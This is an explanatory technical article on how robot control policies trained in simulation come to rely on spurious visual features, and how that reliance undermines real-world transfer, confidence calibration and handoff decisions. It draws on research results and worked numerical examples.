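# Spurious feature reliance in simulation-to-real transfer of learned control policies

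## Policies trained in simulation and the features they can come to rely on

A robot's control policy is a learned function that maps sensor readings to motor commands. Many developers train policies in simulators, where practice is inexpensive and crashes damage no hardware, and then install them on physical machines. This transfer can fail because of spurious feature reliance, in which the policy learns to follow a feature of the scene, often a colour, texture or camera angle, that happened to correlate with the right action in the simulator. When that correlation no longer holds in the real world, the policy keeps following the feature. Its confidence can depend on the same feature, so the robot may continue when it should hand over control, or stop and ask for help when it could have managed alone.

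### How training produces a policy

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ as a mapping from the state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings to an action $a$. A policy can choose one action for each state or assign probabilities to several. A real robot has no direct access to the state, so its policy computes a compact set of numbers, its internal representation, from camera images, joint readings and perhaps a depth map. Training determines which image features the representation retains and which of those affect the action.

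Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The designer specifies a reward $r_t$ for each time step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. One of the earliest algorithms of this type, REINFORCE, runs the policy for an episode, adds up the reward, and raises the probability of actions in episodes that went well. The formula scores outcomes. It has no term for the reason an action worked.

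Imitation learning instead starts from recordings of a person or a program doing the task. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, this approach is attractive because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring. Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They use reinforcement learning to train an expert with information that only a simulator can supply, such as exact object positions, and then train a second policy to imitate the expert using only observations that real sensors can provide. Behaviour cloning also underlies many generalist robot policies, which are large models trained on many tasks and datasets. Those that take a language instruction along with images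 are called vision-language-action models.

Both methods, especially reinforcement learning, need a great deal of data, which is the main reason for using simulation. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year gathering 76,000 trajectories on real robots for DROID, a 2024 dataset. The developers of GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates simulation's advantage, because a simulated trajectory contains only the consequences that a physics engine can compute.

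Policies trained in simulation now work on some real robots. In 2020, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund) described success outside simulated worlds as limited, but by 2025 *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues) listed successes that included four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely transfer without further training on the real machine, whereas manipulation (handling objects) typically still requires some real data.

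### The reality gap

The reality gap is the set of differences between simulator and world. Aljalbout and colleagues define its two main parts as average dissimilarities:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

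Here $T$ gives the next state after an action, $O$ gives the sensor readings in a state, and $D$ is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first quantity is the physics gap. The second covers all sensing, and the part that comes from cameras is the visual gap.

A single robot can face both a visual gap and a physics gap between simulation and reality. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes a walking robot with an arm that learned in simulation to pick up small objects. Its visual gap is the mismatch between rendered and camera pixels, which the developers narrowed by giving the policy only a depth map and an outline of the relevant objects. Its physics gap arises partly because the real arm tracks commanded positions imperfectly and may be mounted slightly off its nominal position, which is enough to make it miss a small object.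 Narrowing one gap need not narrow the other. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, warns that simulated trajectories can look plausible and still be dynamically wrong.

Aljalbout and colleagues define a separate quantity, the performance gap $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$. (*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) uses "sim-to-real gap" only for this drop in performance.) The distinction matters because a simulator cannot copy the world perfectly, but a policy can still transfer successfully if it is robust to the remaining differences. For example, the wrong shade of grey on a simulated wall does no harm unless the policy's steering depends on that shade. Reliance on spurious features is one way an otherwise harmless difference in the simulator can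 make the robot fail.

### Spurious features, distractors and missing features

A warehouse robot might learn in simulation to brake wherever people cross its path. If the simulated floor is yellow at every crossing and grey elsewhere, a policy that brakes on yellow does perfectly in training. But in the real warehouse, the crossings might be grey, or the whole floor might be yellow. Floor colour is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the right action in training but has no stable connection to that action, so the prediction can fail at deployment.

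On the wall of the same hall hangs a poster. Posters turned up at random in the simulator and predicted nothing. The poster is a *distractor*, a part of the observation that has no bearing on the right action, whether or not the policy uses it. At the far end stands a glass door, and the simulator contained no glass. The door is a *missing feature*, something that matters in the world but that the policy ignores or cannot represent, because it did not matter in simulation. (By these definitions the yellow floor is a distractor as well, one that happened to carry information during training.)

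The distinction has a mathematical form. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits an observation into a causal feature $u$, such as an object's shape and position, and a shortcut feature $v$, such as a background texture that always accompanied the object in the training data. An ideal policy satisfies

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u),$$

which is to say that once $u$ is given, changing $v$ leaves the action alone. A policy that has learned the shortcut violates the equation. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) puts the condition on the data instead: a spurious correlation exists when the mutual information $I_{\text{train}}(a,v)$ between the action and the irrelevant factors is above zero, meaning that $v$ helps to predict $a$ in the training set. These are different claims and need different evidence. One can establish the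 correlation by inspecting the training data. Establishing that a policy relies on it takes a test of the policy, because the policy may have learned $u$ anyway. In the warehouse, $I_{\text{train}}$ is positive for the floor and roughly zero for the poster. The glass door appears in neither $u$ nor $v$.

The remedies also differ. Randomly recolouring the simulated floor would break the link between yellow and braking. This is a simple case of domain randomisation, which means training across many simulator variants with randomly drawn appearance or physics. It would not help with the door, since no variant contains glass. Adding glass might not help either, because real depth sensors drop out on transparent surfaces, as *Physical AI* notes, while Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulated ones typically assume ideal projection. The policy could then learn to stop for glass doors using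 a depth reading that the real sensor never supplies.

*CUPID* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the demonstrations a policy learns from, documents a case where background colour was a spurious feature. The demonstrations were real, so this is not a sim-to-real result. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The two motions were equally common in the training set, but each occurred more often with a certain background colour. The policy was tested against the white background associated with the horizontal pull, with slight changes to the number and position of the surrounding books. Removing the demonstrations that drove the failures, which were horizontal pulls against white, gave a policy that succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival filtering method, which trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful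 ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. This suggests that a diagnosis based only on what accompanies failure can single out the very feature that should decide the motion.

### Misjudged limits

What a robot does when it is about to fail partly determines whether the failure does damage. A *handoff* passes control from the policy to a person or another controller. *Conservative behaviour* is a broader term for slowing, stopping, asking for help or choosing a low-risk action, at some loss of performance. A confidence score can trigger either one. *VLAConf* (2026) defines this score as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything observed so far. The score may be computed before the robot first moves or updated during the attempt.

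For many policies, "confidence" measures how strongly the policy favours its next action, which can differ from how likely it is to succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot may keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because imitating demonstrated actions does not explicitly teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. With $C$ for the reported confidence and $Y=1$ for success, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write perfect calibration as

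$$P(Y=1\mid C=c)=c \quad\text{for every } c.$$

Of the trials on which the robot reports 80%, it should complete 80%.

A policy's confidence can be wrong in two ways. If it is confident when it is about to fail, the robot carries on and nobody takes over. If it is doubtful when it would succeed, the robot is needlessly cautious. Zollo and Zemel found both errors in generalist policies fine-tuned for the tasks in a simulated benchmark, so this work also didn't test transfer to a real robot. On failed runs, the policy's certainty about its next action could stay high near the end, when the task had already failed. They also outlined an alarm for a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack, which would halt the robot near an object if its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one run, confidence dropped well before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the alarm would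 have been useful. In another, confidence dropped during the grasp but the robot went on to finish the task, so stopping it would have been unnecessary. Changing the alarm's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better confidence score.

A single spurious feature can make a policy too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others. A warehouse robot that slows down for yellow rather than for crossings will crawl needlessly through an all-yellow hall and drive through grey crossings at full speed. A confidence score built on the same representation may give no warning at the grey crossings. Training can also make a policy cautious without any confidence score being involved. According to *Physical AI*, overly broad randomisation does this without fixing the failures seen in deployment.

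Calibration is measured as an average over situations, so a well-calibrated robot can still be overconfident in some of them. Suppose the robot reports a 90% chance of success on every trip, succeeds on all trips that avoid the glass door, and succeeds on half of those that pass it. If a fifth of trips pass the door, overall success is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, and the robot is perfectly calibrated. It still has a blind spot, a region where it errs systematically because training and the world differ. Its score is useless for deciding when to call someone because it is the same on every trip. At a site where half the trips pass the door, success falls to 75% while the reported figure stays at 90%. A calibration result therefore holds for the mix of situations in which it was measured, and good calibration in a simulator is weak evidence of good calibration in a warehouse.

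### What each kind of evidence can show

*Physical AI* restates a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on behaviour cloning. If the penalty at each step is at most 1 and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visits, the excess penalty over $T$ steps can be of order $T^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$ that is 10, a hundred times the 0.1 that independent mistakes would add up to. So a rare misreading of floor colour may matter more than its frequency suggests. This is a worst case under stated assumptions, and how close a given robot comes to it has to be measured.

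Simulators allow tighter control than physical laboratories. An experimenter can rerun an identical scene with one texture changed and attribute any difference in the policy's behavior to the texture. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes varying the placement of objects, their number, surface textures, lighting and camera position. New textures and lighting should not change the correct action. Moving the target object does change it, and moving the camera changes how pixels relate to positions in space, so a drop in performance in either of those two tests does not by itself reveal a spurious feature. Even after an irrelevant change, a drop could mean either that the policy relied on what changed or that the new image was unlike anything in training and disrupted the representation as a whole.

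Simulator results are also weak evidence of real performance until someone compares them with real trials. One check is whether the simulator and real trials rank several policies in the same order. *Physical AI* describes another method, SureSim, which estimates the simulator's bias from a small number of paired real and simulated trials, then uses that estimate to correct the results of a large batch of simulated trials. SureSim needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for an equally precise estimate, a modest reduction, and the correction holds only for the policies and conditions that the pairs covered. Experiments that train a policy in one simulator and test it in another can demonstrate a mechanism, but they do not measure transfer to a physical robot.

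Hardware trials measure a policy's real-world success rate directly, but they are few and hard to repeat. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Zollo and Zemel used simulation because running enough real trials to study calibration error would have been prohibitively expensive. The cause of a failure is also hard to identify, since paint, lighting, friction and camera mounting all change at once when a robot leaves the simulator. Engineers can help narrow it down by replaying identical commands in simulation and on the robot to expose the physics gap, or by comparing sensor readings for matched states to expose the visual gap.

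A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as floor colour or whether an image is simulated, from the policy's internal representation. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the policy may not act on it. A probe therefore needs to be paired with an experiment that alters the feature and measures whether the policy's actions change.

Handoff experiments address the practical question most directly because they record whether control was transferred at the right moment. Their results depend on who takes over, how heavily interruptions are penalized, and what the experimenter counts as a failure. When a person takes over, the robot's attempt ends, and nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded unless someone can reset the scene and run the policy again. One alarm in the wine-bottle example can be called needless only because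 nobody acted on it and the simulated run continued to its end.

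## Why simulation training favours spurious features and inflates confidence

A simulator contains only the variation its developers put into it. In the simulated warehouse with the yellow crossings, a policy that brakes for yellow and a policy that brakes for crossings take the same action in every frame, so they earn the same reward and make the same errors on any demonstration recorded there. Rendering more frames would not distinguish them, because yellow and crossings would still always appear together.

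### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the procedure is sensitive only to that performance, which predictor it returns depends on something else, such as the random starting weights. They repeatedly trained large models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. None of the models controlled a robot, but a policy trained in simulation has the same weakness if its developers test it only in that simulator.

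They separate this from *structural* failure, in which the best possible predictor for the training data has to use the spurious feature. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried some of the doctors' judgement, which the rest of the image might not contain, so ignoring the ink would have reduced accuracy in training. Relying on the yellow floor is a case of underspecification if the policy can see crossings perfectly well, but a structural failure if crossings are hard to see and the floor is easy to see.

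*CIVIL* (2025), which presents a method for learning from demonstrations, describes the same ambiguity with a coffee cup. If the cup is always next to a bowl, the robot can infer the cup's position from the bowl's and still grasp the cup every time in training.

### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem by holding a task's dynamics fixed and changing only what the policy observes. *Observational overfitting* is their term for a policy that fits properties of the observation which have no bearing on those dynamics. In one linear version, the observation has two blocks, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$. The first presents the state $s$ in the same way in every training level. The second presents it in a way redrawn for each level $\theta$, much as a game might change its scenery. If the best action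 is $Ps$ and both matrices have orthonormal columns, then with only one training level every policy of the form

$$K_\alpha=\left[\alpha P W_c^{\top},\ (1-\alpha)P W_\theta^{\top}\right]$$

is perfect, because its output is $\alpha Ps+(1-\alpha)Ps=Ps$. Only $\alpha=1$ is right in every level. In a new level $\theta'$ the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)P W_\theta^{\top}W_{\theta'}s$, which is a scrambled version of the state.

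Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the second block in a one-step form of this problem. Both blocks carry the same signal during training, so each update changes both in the same proportion, and a policy that starts from zero weights ends at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The split depends on amplitude. If the policy reads one relevant number and a background copy that is $t$ times as large, gradient descent from zero gives the background a $t^2/(1+t^2)$ share of the output. At $t=3$ that share is 90%, so if the background reverses sign at deployment, the output does too and the robot turns the wrong way.

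A well-known example of spurious feature reliance comes from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward was horizontal progress through a level. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. A policy given only the scoreboard as input still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the mean score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, against a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gains are real but small, and the policies could still use other irrelevant features, since the saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures.

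With enough variety, a network can no longer learn a shortcut of this kind. In a memorisation test, Song and colleagues showed three networks only the block that changes from level to level. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and the largest could not memorise even two. The number of simulator variants needed therefore depends on the network, and a larger network does not necessarily need more.

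### Predictive features and easy features

Two features in a simulator are usually correlated but not identical. A statistically optimal learner would weigh each by how well it predicts the action, but networks also favour features that are easy to extract.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties *predictivity* and *availability*. They built classification problems with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less predictive but more available, for example because it had a larger amplitude. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of an optimal classifier, which would also use it somewhat. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and the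 excess was greater in deeper networks. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a square and a circle. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the circle when the circle was larger, even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds and floors fill much of a robot's camera image, so they are likely to be highly available.

Depth had the opposite effect in the linear control problems of Song and colleagues, where adding layers narrowed the gap between training and test performance. The two results concern different situations, because the irrelevant block in their problems exactly duplicated the relevant one. Still, the results suggest that no single architectural change is likely to remove shortcuts in general.

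Neural networks can rely entirely on easy features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing zero with a car and one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits between the classes reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect. In other synthetic data, networks relied exclusively on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy, even though complex features allowed 100%. They also remained highly confident when several complex features contradicted the simple one.

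These were small classifiers, mostly trained on artificial data, and they predate current robot policies. More recent work qualifies the earlier results but does not overturn them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. A simulator that ties floor colour more tightly to braking may therefore make the colour both more predictive and easier to learn. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that some vision-language-action models are much more susceptible to visual shortcuts than others, depending on the pretrained vision-language model inside them.

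Predictivity alone also cannot explain one result on a real robot. In the bookshelf task from the previous section, the stacked book was the more reliable cue for the correct motion. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the policy trained on all the real demonstrations still succeeded in only 44% of trials against the white background, because it often pulled the target book out horizontally and let the book on top fall.

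### Causal confusion

A policy's own actions can break a correlation even if the robot never leaves the simulator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that imitates the driver from images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes. If the dashboard is masked, the same network learns to attend to pedestrians. *Causal confusion* means mistaking a correlate of the expert's action for its cause, and its symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information.

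In their formal account, the expert's action $A^t$ depends on an unknown subset of the observed features $X^t$. The previous state and action influence all the observed features, so some that have no effect on $A^t$ are still correlated with it. Behaviour cloning learns $p(A^t\mid X^t)$, the action that tends to accompany an observation. To be robust when its own actions affect what it observes, a policy needs $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$, the action the expert would take if somebody set the features by hand. For example, a driver would not brake because somebody had switched on the brake light.

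De Haan and colleagues added a display of the previous action to several simulated control tasks. In Pong, the policy with this display predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when it played. They also cite earlier results from a driving simulator based on GTA V, where giving a policy the car's recent trajectory improved its predictions, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision figures alone would be weak evidence because the spread between runs was large (5.7 and 2.6, respectively).

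*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examined a narrower case, in which policies that see several past frames learn to repeat the previous action. Causal confusion has persisted beyond these early systems, and *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of human gaze to guide imitation, still treats it as common.

De Haan and colleagues propose training policies that each use a different subset of the features, then running them in the environment or querying an expert to find out which subset is right. Running them in a simulator would expose reliance on the brake light, because a policy that waits for the light before braking never brakes. It would miss reliance on the yellow floor, because the simulated floor is yellow at every crossing however the robot drives, and a policy that follows the colour succeeds every time unless someone changes it. Reinforcement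 learning has the same limit, since its trial and error takes place in the same simulated building.

### Datasets made of separate pieces

A spurious correlation can also appear when developers pool datasets that don't contain it individually. Suppose one laboratory films a robot from the left as it picks up bananas, and another films a robot from the right as it picks up watermelons. The viewpoint predicts nothing within either dataset, but it predicts the fruit in the combined data.

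Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, turn this into a theory. With $u$ again for the relevant factors and $v$ for the irrelevant ones, they assume that the two are independent within each sub-dataset and that all sub-datasets have equal weight. They measure the dependence that arises from pooling by the normalised mutual information

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

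where $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The result is 0 if $u$ and $v$ are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two sub-datasets with no values of $u$ or $v$ in common,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4},\qquad C_{\text{diversity}}=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

When each sub-dataset has one fruit and one viewpoint, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. When each has two equally common fruits and two equally common viewpoints, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 4 bits and $\bar I$ falls to 0.5.

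The proof shows that $I(u,v)$ itself stays at exactly 1 bit however diverse the sub-datasets are, because the viewpoint still reveals which of the two an image came from. The fall occurs only because that bit becomes a smaller part of the total variety. Greater diversity may well make the shortcut harder to learn, but the information remains in the data.

Overlap between the sub-datasets does reduce the information. Xing and colleagues define $C_{\text{interleave}}$ by adding up, over every value that both sub-datasets contain, the value's probability in one and its probability in the other, for $u$ and $v$ together. It runs from 0 with no overlap to 4 when all values are shared. Their second result is the bound

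$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-C_{\text{interleave}}}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4-C_{\text{interleave}}}.$$

The bound requires shared values to be equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition the paper leaves out. Suppose both contain the same two fruits and the same two viewpoints, but bananas and the left view each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. All values are shared, so the bound is 0, yet the true value of $\bar I$ is about 0.32. Including a few grey crossings in a mostly yellow simulator is therefore not enough to make floor colour uninformative.

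Third, they suggest that shortcuts become more likely when the sub-datasets look very different but have similar tasks. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first gradient on each feature's weight is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the action, so placing the backgrounds $t$ times as far apart makes the background's gradient roughly $t$ times as large. Later in training, a linear model can correct this imbalance unless the two features are perfectly correlated. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models show little shortcut bias and nonlinear ones show more.

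The theory was a response to Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one. They estimated visual diversity as the inverse of the average similarity between pairs of images in a sub-dataset, and disparity as the same quantity for pairs drawn from different sub-datasets. Diversity was far lower than in common image collections, and the sub-datasets formed clusters with little overlap in plots of the image features. Their experiments, in simulation and on a real arm, agree with the direction of the theory, but they used policies trained on demonstrations and did not measure sim-to-real transfer. The reasoning applies most directly to co-training, where a policy learns from simulated and real data together. If the simulated and real data cover different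 tasks, the look of the image predicts the task.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a robot must choose between two actions that are equally likely to be right. It has a relevant cue that indicates the right action 90% of the time and a background cue that does so 99% of the time in simulation. Given the right action, the errors of the two cues are independent. An optimal learner multiplies the odds, which are 9 to 1 for the relevant cue and 99 to 1 for the background:

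$$\text{cues agree: } \frac{9\times 99}{9\times 99+1}=\frac{891}{892}\approx 99.9\%,\qquad \text{cues disagree: } \frac{99}{99+9}=\frac{11}{12}\approx 91.7\%.$$

In simulation, the background is more likely to be correct when the cues disagree, so the learner always follows it. The learner is right 99% of the time, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The error appears at deployment, where the background is right only half the time, although the relevant cue is as reliable as before.

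| | Cues agree | Cues disagree | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions in simulation | 89.2% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy in simulation | 99.9% | 91.7% | 99% |
| Share of decisions at deployment | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy at deployment | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Confidence at deployment | 99.9% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

The robot's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, while its average confidence falls only from 99% to 95.8%. A rule that hands control to a person when confidence is below 85% is never triggered. When the cues disagree, the robot is wrong nine times out of ten, with 91.7% confidence.

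The score still ranks the cases correctly, since confidence is lower where accuracy is lower. A threshold of 95% would hand over every disagreement and leave the robot with decisions it gets right 90% of the time. But a developer who sees only simulator results has little reason to set the threshold that high, because in the simulator it would interrupt 10.8% of decisions, 91.7% of which the policy would have made correctly.

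Now suppose training had made the background uninformative, for instance by assigning floor colours at random. The optimal learner would then follow the relevant cue. Its accuracy in simulation would drop from 99% to 90%, so a developer comparing simulator scores would prefer the first policy. At deployment, however, the second policy's accuracy and confidence would both be 90%.

A novelty detector, which flags observations unlike the training data, cannot make up for the difference. If the real background looks new, the detector hands over every time. This is sensible for the first policy, which is right half the time, but for the second it means interrupting a robot that is right 90% of the time. The detector measures how unusual the image is, not whether the policy uses the unusual part. It can also miss the problem altogether if the real building has the same yellow and grey floors in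 different places, because each image may look familiar even though the pairing of colour and action has changed.

### Why ensembles need not help

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several copies of a policy with different random starting weights, and to treat disagreement among them as a warning. This fails in the two-cue example because every optimal learner computes the same 99.9% and 91.7% from the same data, so all members agree even when they are wrong. Training each member on a different random part of the data does not help either, since the background is 99% reliable in every part.

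Ensemble members can disagree when the training data don't determine which feature to use. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs identical except for the random seed could yield predictors with different shortcuts, so an ensemble of such predictors could give a useful warning. How often it does depends on how strongly training favours one feature. If each of five members independently adopts the background with probability one half, all five do so about 3% of the time. If simplicity or a large pixel footprint raises that probability to 95%, all five do so 77% of the time, and in those cases the ensemble gives no warning. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles could fail to remove the preference for the simplest feature in their datasets, which is closer to the second case.

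### Where real networks depart from the example

The example assumes a learner that computes exact probabilities. A network of the kind Shah and colleagues describe might ignore the relevant cue entirely and report 99% confidence in every decision. It would still be right half the time at deployment, but its confidence would no longer fall when the cues conflict, so it would never drop below even the 95% threshold. Reinforcement learning can produce similar overconfidence for a different reason. The policy with the highest expected reward here always takes the action that the background indicates, so a developer who reads its action probabilities as confidence would see 100%.

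The optimal learner would also stop following the background once it became less reliable than the relevant cue, which is 90% reliable. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that a real network may keep following a large, easily extracted background even when its reliability falls below 90%. Weakening a correlation in the simulator may therefore help less than the arithmetic implies.

It is also doubtful that the two cues are independent. Poor simulated lighting could degrade both at once, and their agreement would then justify less than 99.9% confidence. The relevant cue may be less reliable in the real world, where camera images blur and objects are dirty. If its reliability fell from 90% to 75%, the second policy would be overconfident by 15 percentage points even though it uses no spurious feature.

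Finally, the example has only one decision, whereas robots make many in a row. Mistakes can compound, which would make the result worse than 50%. But later decisions can also correct earlier mistakes. A robot that fails to brake for a distant grey crossing sees it from closer a moment later, when the relevant cue may be strong enough to outweigh the floor.

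## Experiments that change only the irrelevant parts of the scene

Repainting the floor of the simulated warehouse would show whether a policy brakes in response to crossings or to the colour yellow. The crossings stay in place, so the correct actions don't change, and performance should drop only if the policy relies on the colour. The same design works for wall textures, lighting, camera position and objects that don't affect the task.

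### Reading a drop in success

Suppose a policy succeeds at rate $s_0$ in the original scene and $s_1$ in the altered one. The absolute drop is $s_0-s_1$, in percentage points, and the relative drop is $(s_0-s_1)/s_0$. A policy that goes from 25% to 14% loses 11 points, which is 44% of its successes. One that goes from 90% to 79% also loses 11 points, but only 12% of its successes. Papers do not always state which of the two they report.

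If a policy ignores the irrelevant features, replacing them changes its success rate only by chance, so a clear drop shows that its actions depend on them. An unchanged success rate is weaker evidence that the policy ignores them, because the new features may change the path the robot takes to a cup without stopping it from picking the cup up.

Both inferences assume that the change left the relevant features intact and visible. An added object can hide the target or block the arm, and a camera moved to one side may no longer show the gripper. A useful control is to train a second policy on the altered scenes. If it succeeds there, the images still contain the information the task requires, so missing information cannot explain the first policy's failure.

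### From video backgrounds to LIBERO-Plus

Before large robot policies existed, researchers ran such tests on small simulated control tasks, such as controlling a walking figure in the DeepMind Control Suite. Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark (2020) trains an agent with one fixed appearance, then tests it with changed colours or a video in the background. The Distracting Control Suite, which Stone and colleagues published in 2021, varies background video, body colour and camera pose at adjustable intensities. Agents that learned from pixels did much worse under these changes. Those agents are now old. A low score on the Distracting Control Suite can also reflect the difficulty of learning amid distractions, since agents can train with the distractions present.

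Current tests use much larger policies. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate, and several vision-language-action models complete over 95% of the tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such policies while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. They drew new wall and table textures from a collection of 950, altered the colour and direction of the light, and moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene. They also added image noise, rearranged objects, reworded instructions and changed the arm's starting pose. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the results measure robustness there rather than transfer to a real robot.

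The table gives success rates, in per cent, for six of the ten policies.

| Policy | Standard scene | New textures | New lighting | New camera view | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
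| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 0.3 | 30.2 |

Averaged over all ten policies, performance drops by 23 points with new textures, 30 with new lighting and 62 with a new camera view. The drop from new textures ranges from 3 to 65 points across policies. OpenVLA loses 51 points, while OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different fine-tuning method, loses 5, so a finding about background reliance in one vision-language-action model is weak evidence about another.

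Some of the apparent robustness to lighting comes from a second camera. OpenVLA-OFT receives images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist image does just as well with new textures, but it loses 27 points under new lighting, compared with 11 for the version with both images. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the fixed camera. Three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, whereas blacking out both cameras reduced success almost to zero. A small drop under new lighting can therefore mean that the policy was using a close-up view that the lighting barely affected.

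The camera results are the largest and the hardest to interpret, since moving a camera also changes how pixels relate to positions in space. But the new views in LIBERO-Plus mostly contained enough information for the task. After Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from varied scenes, it succeeded in 92.8% of trials with new camera views, compared with 55.6% without that training. The original policies had learned a mapping from pixels to locations that was valid for one camera position. This is a kind of reliance on the viewpoint, but it is less obviously a shortcut than braking for yellow paint.

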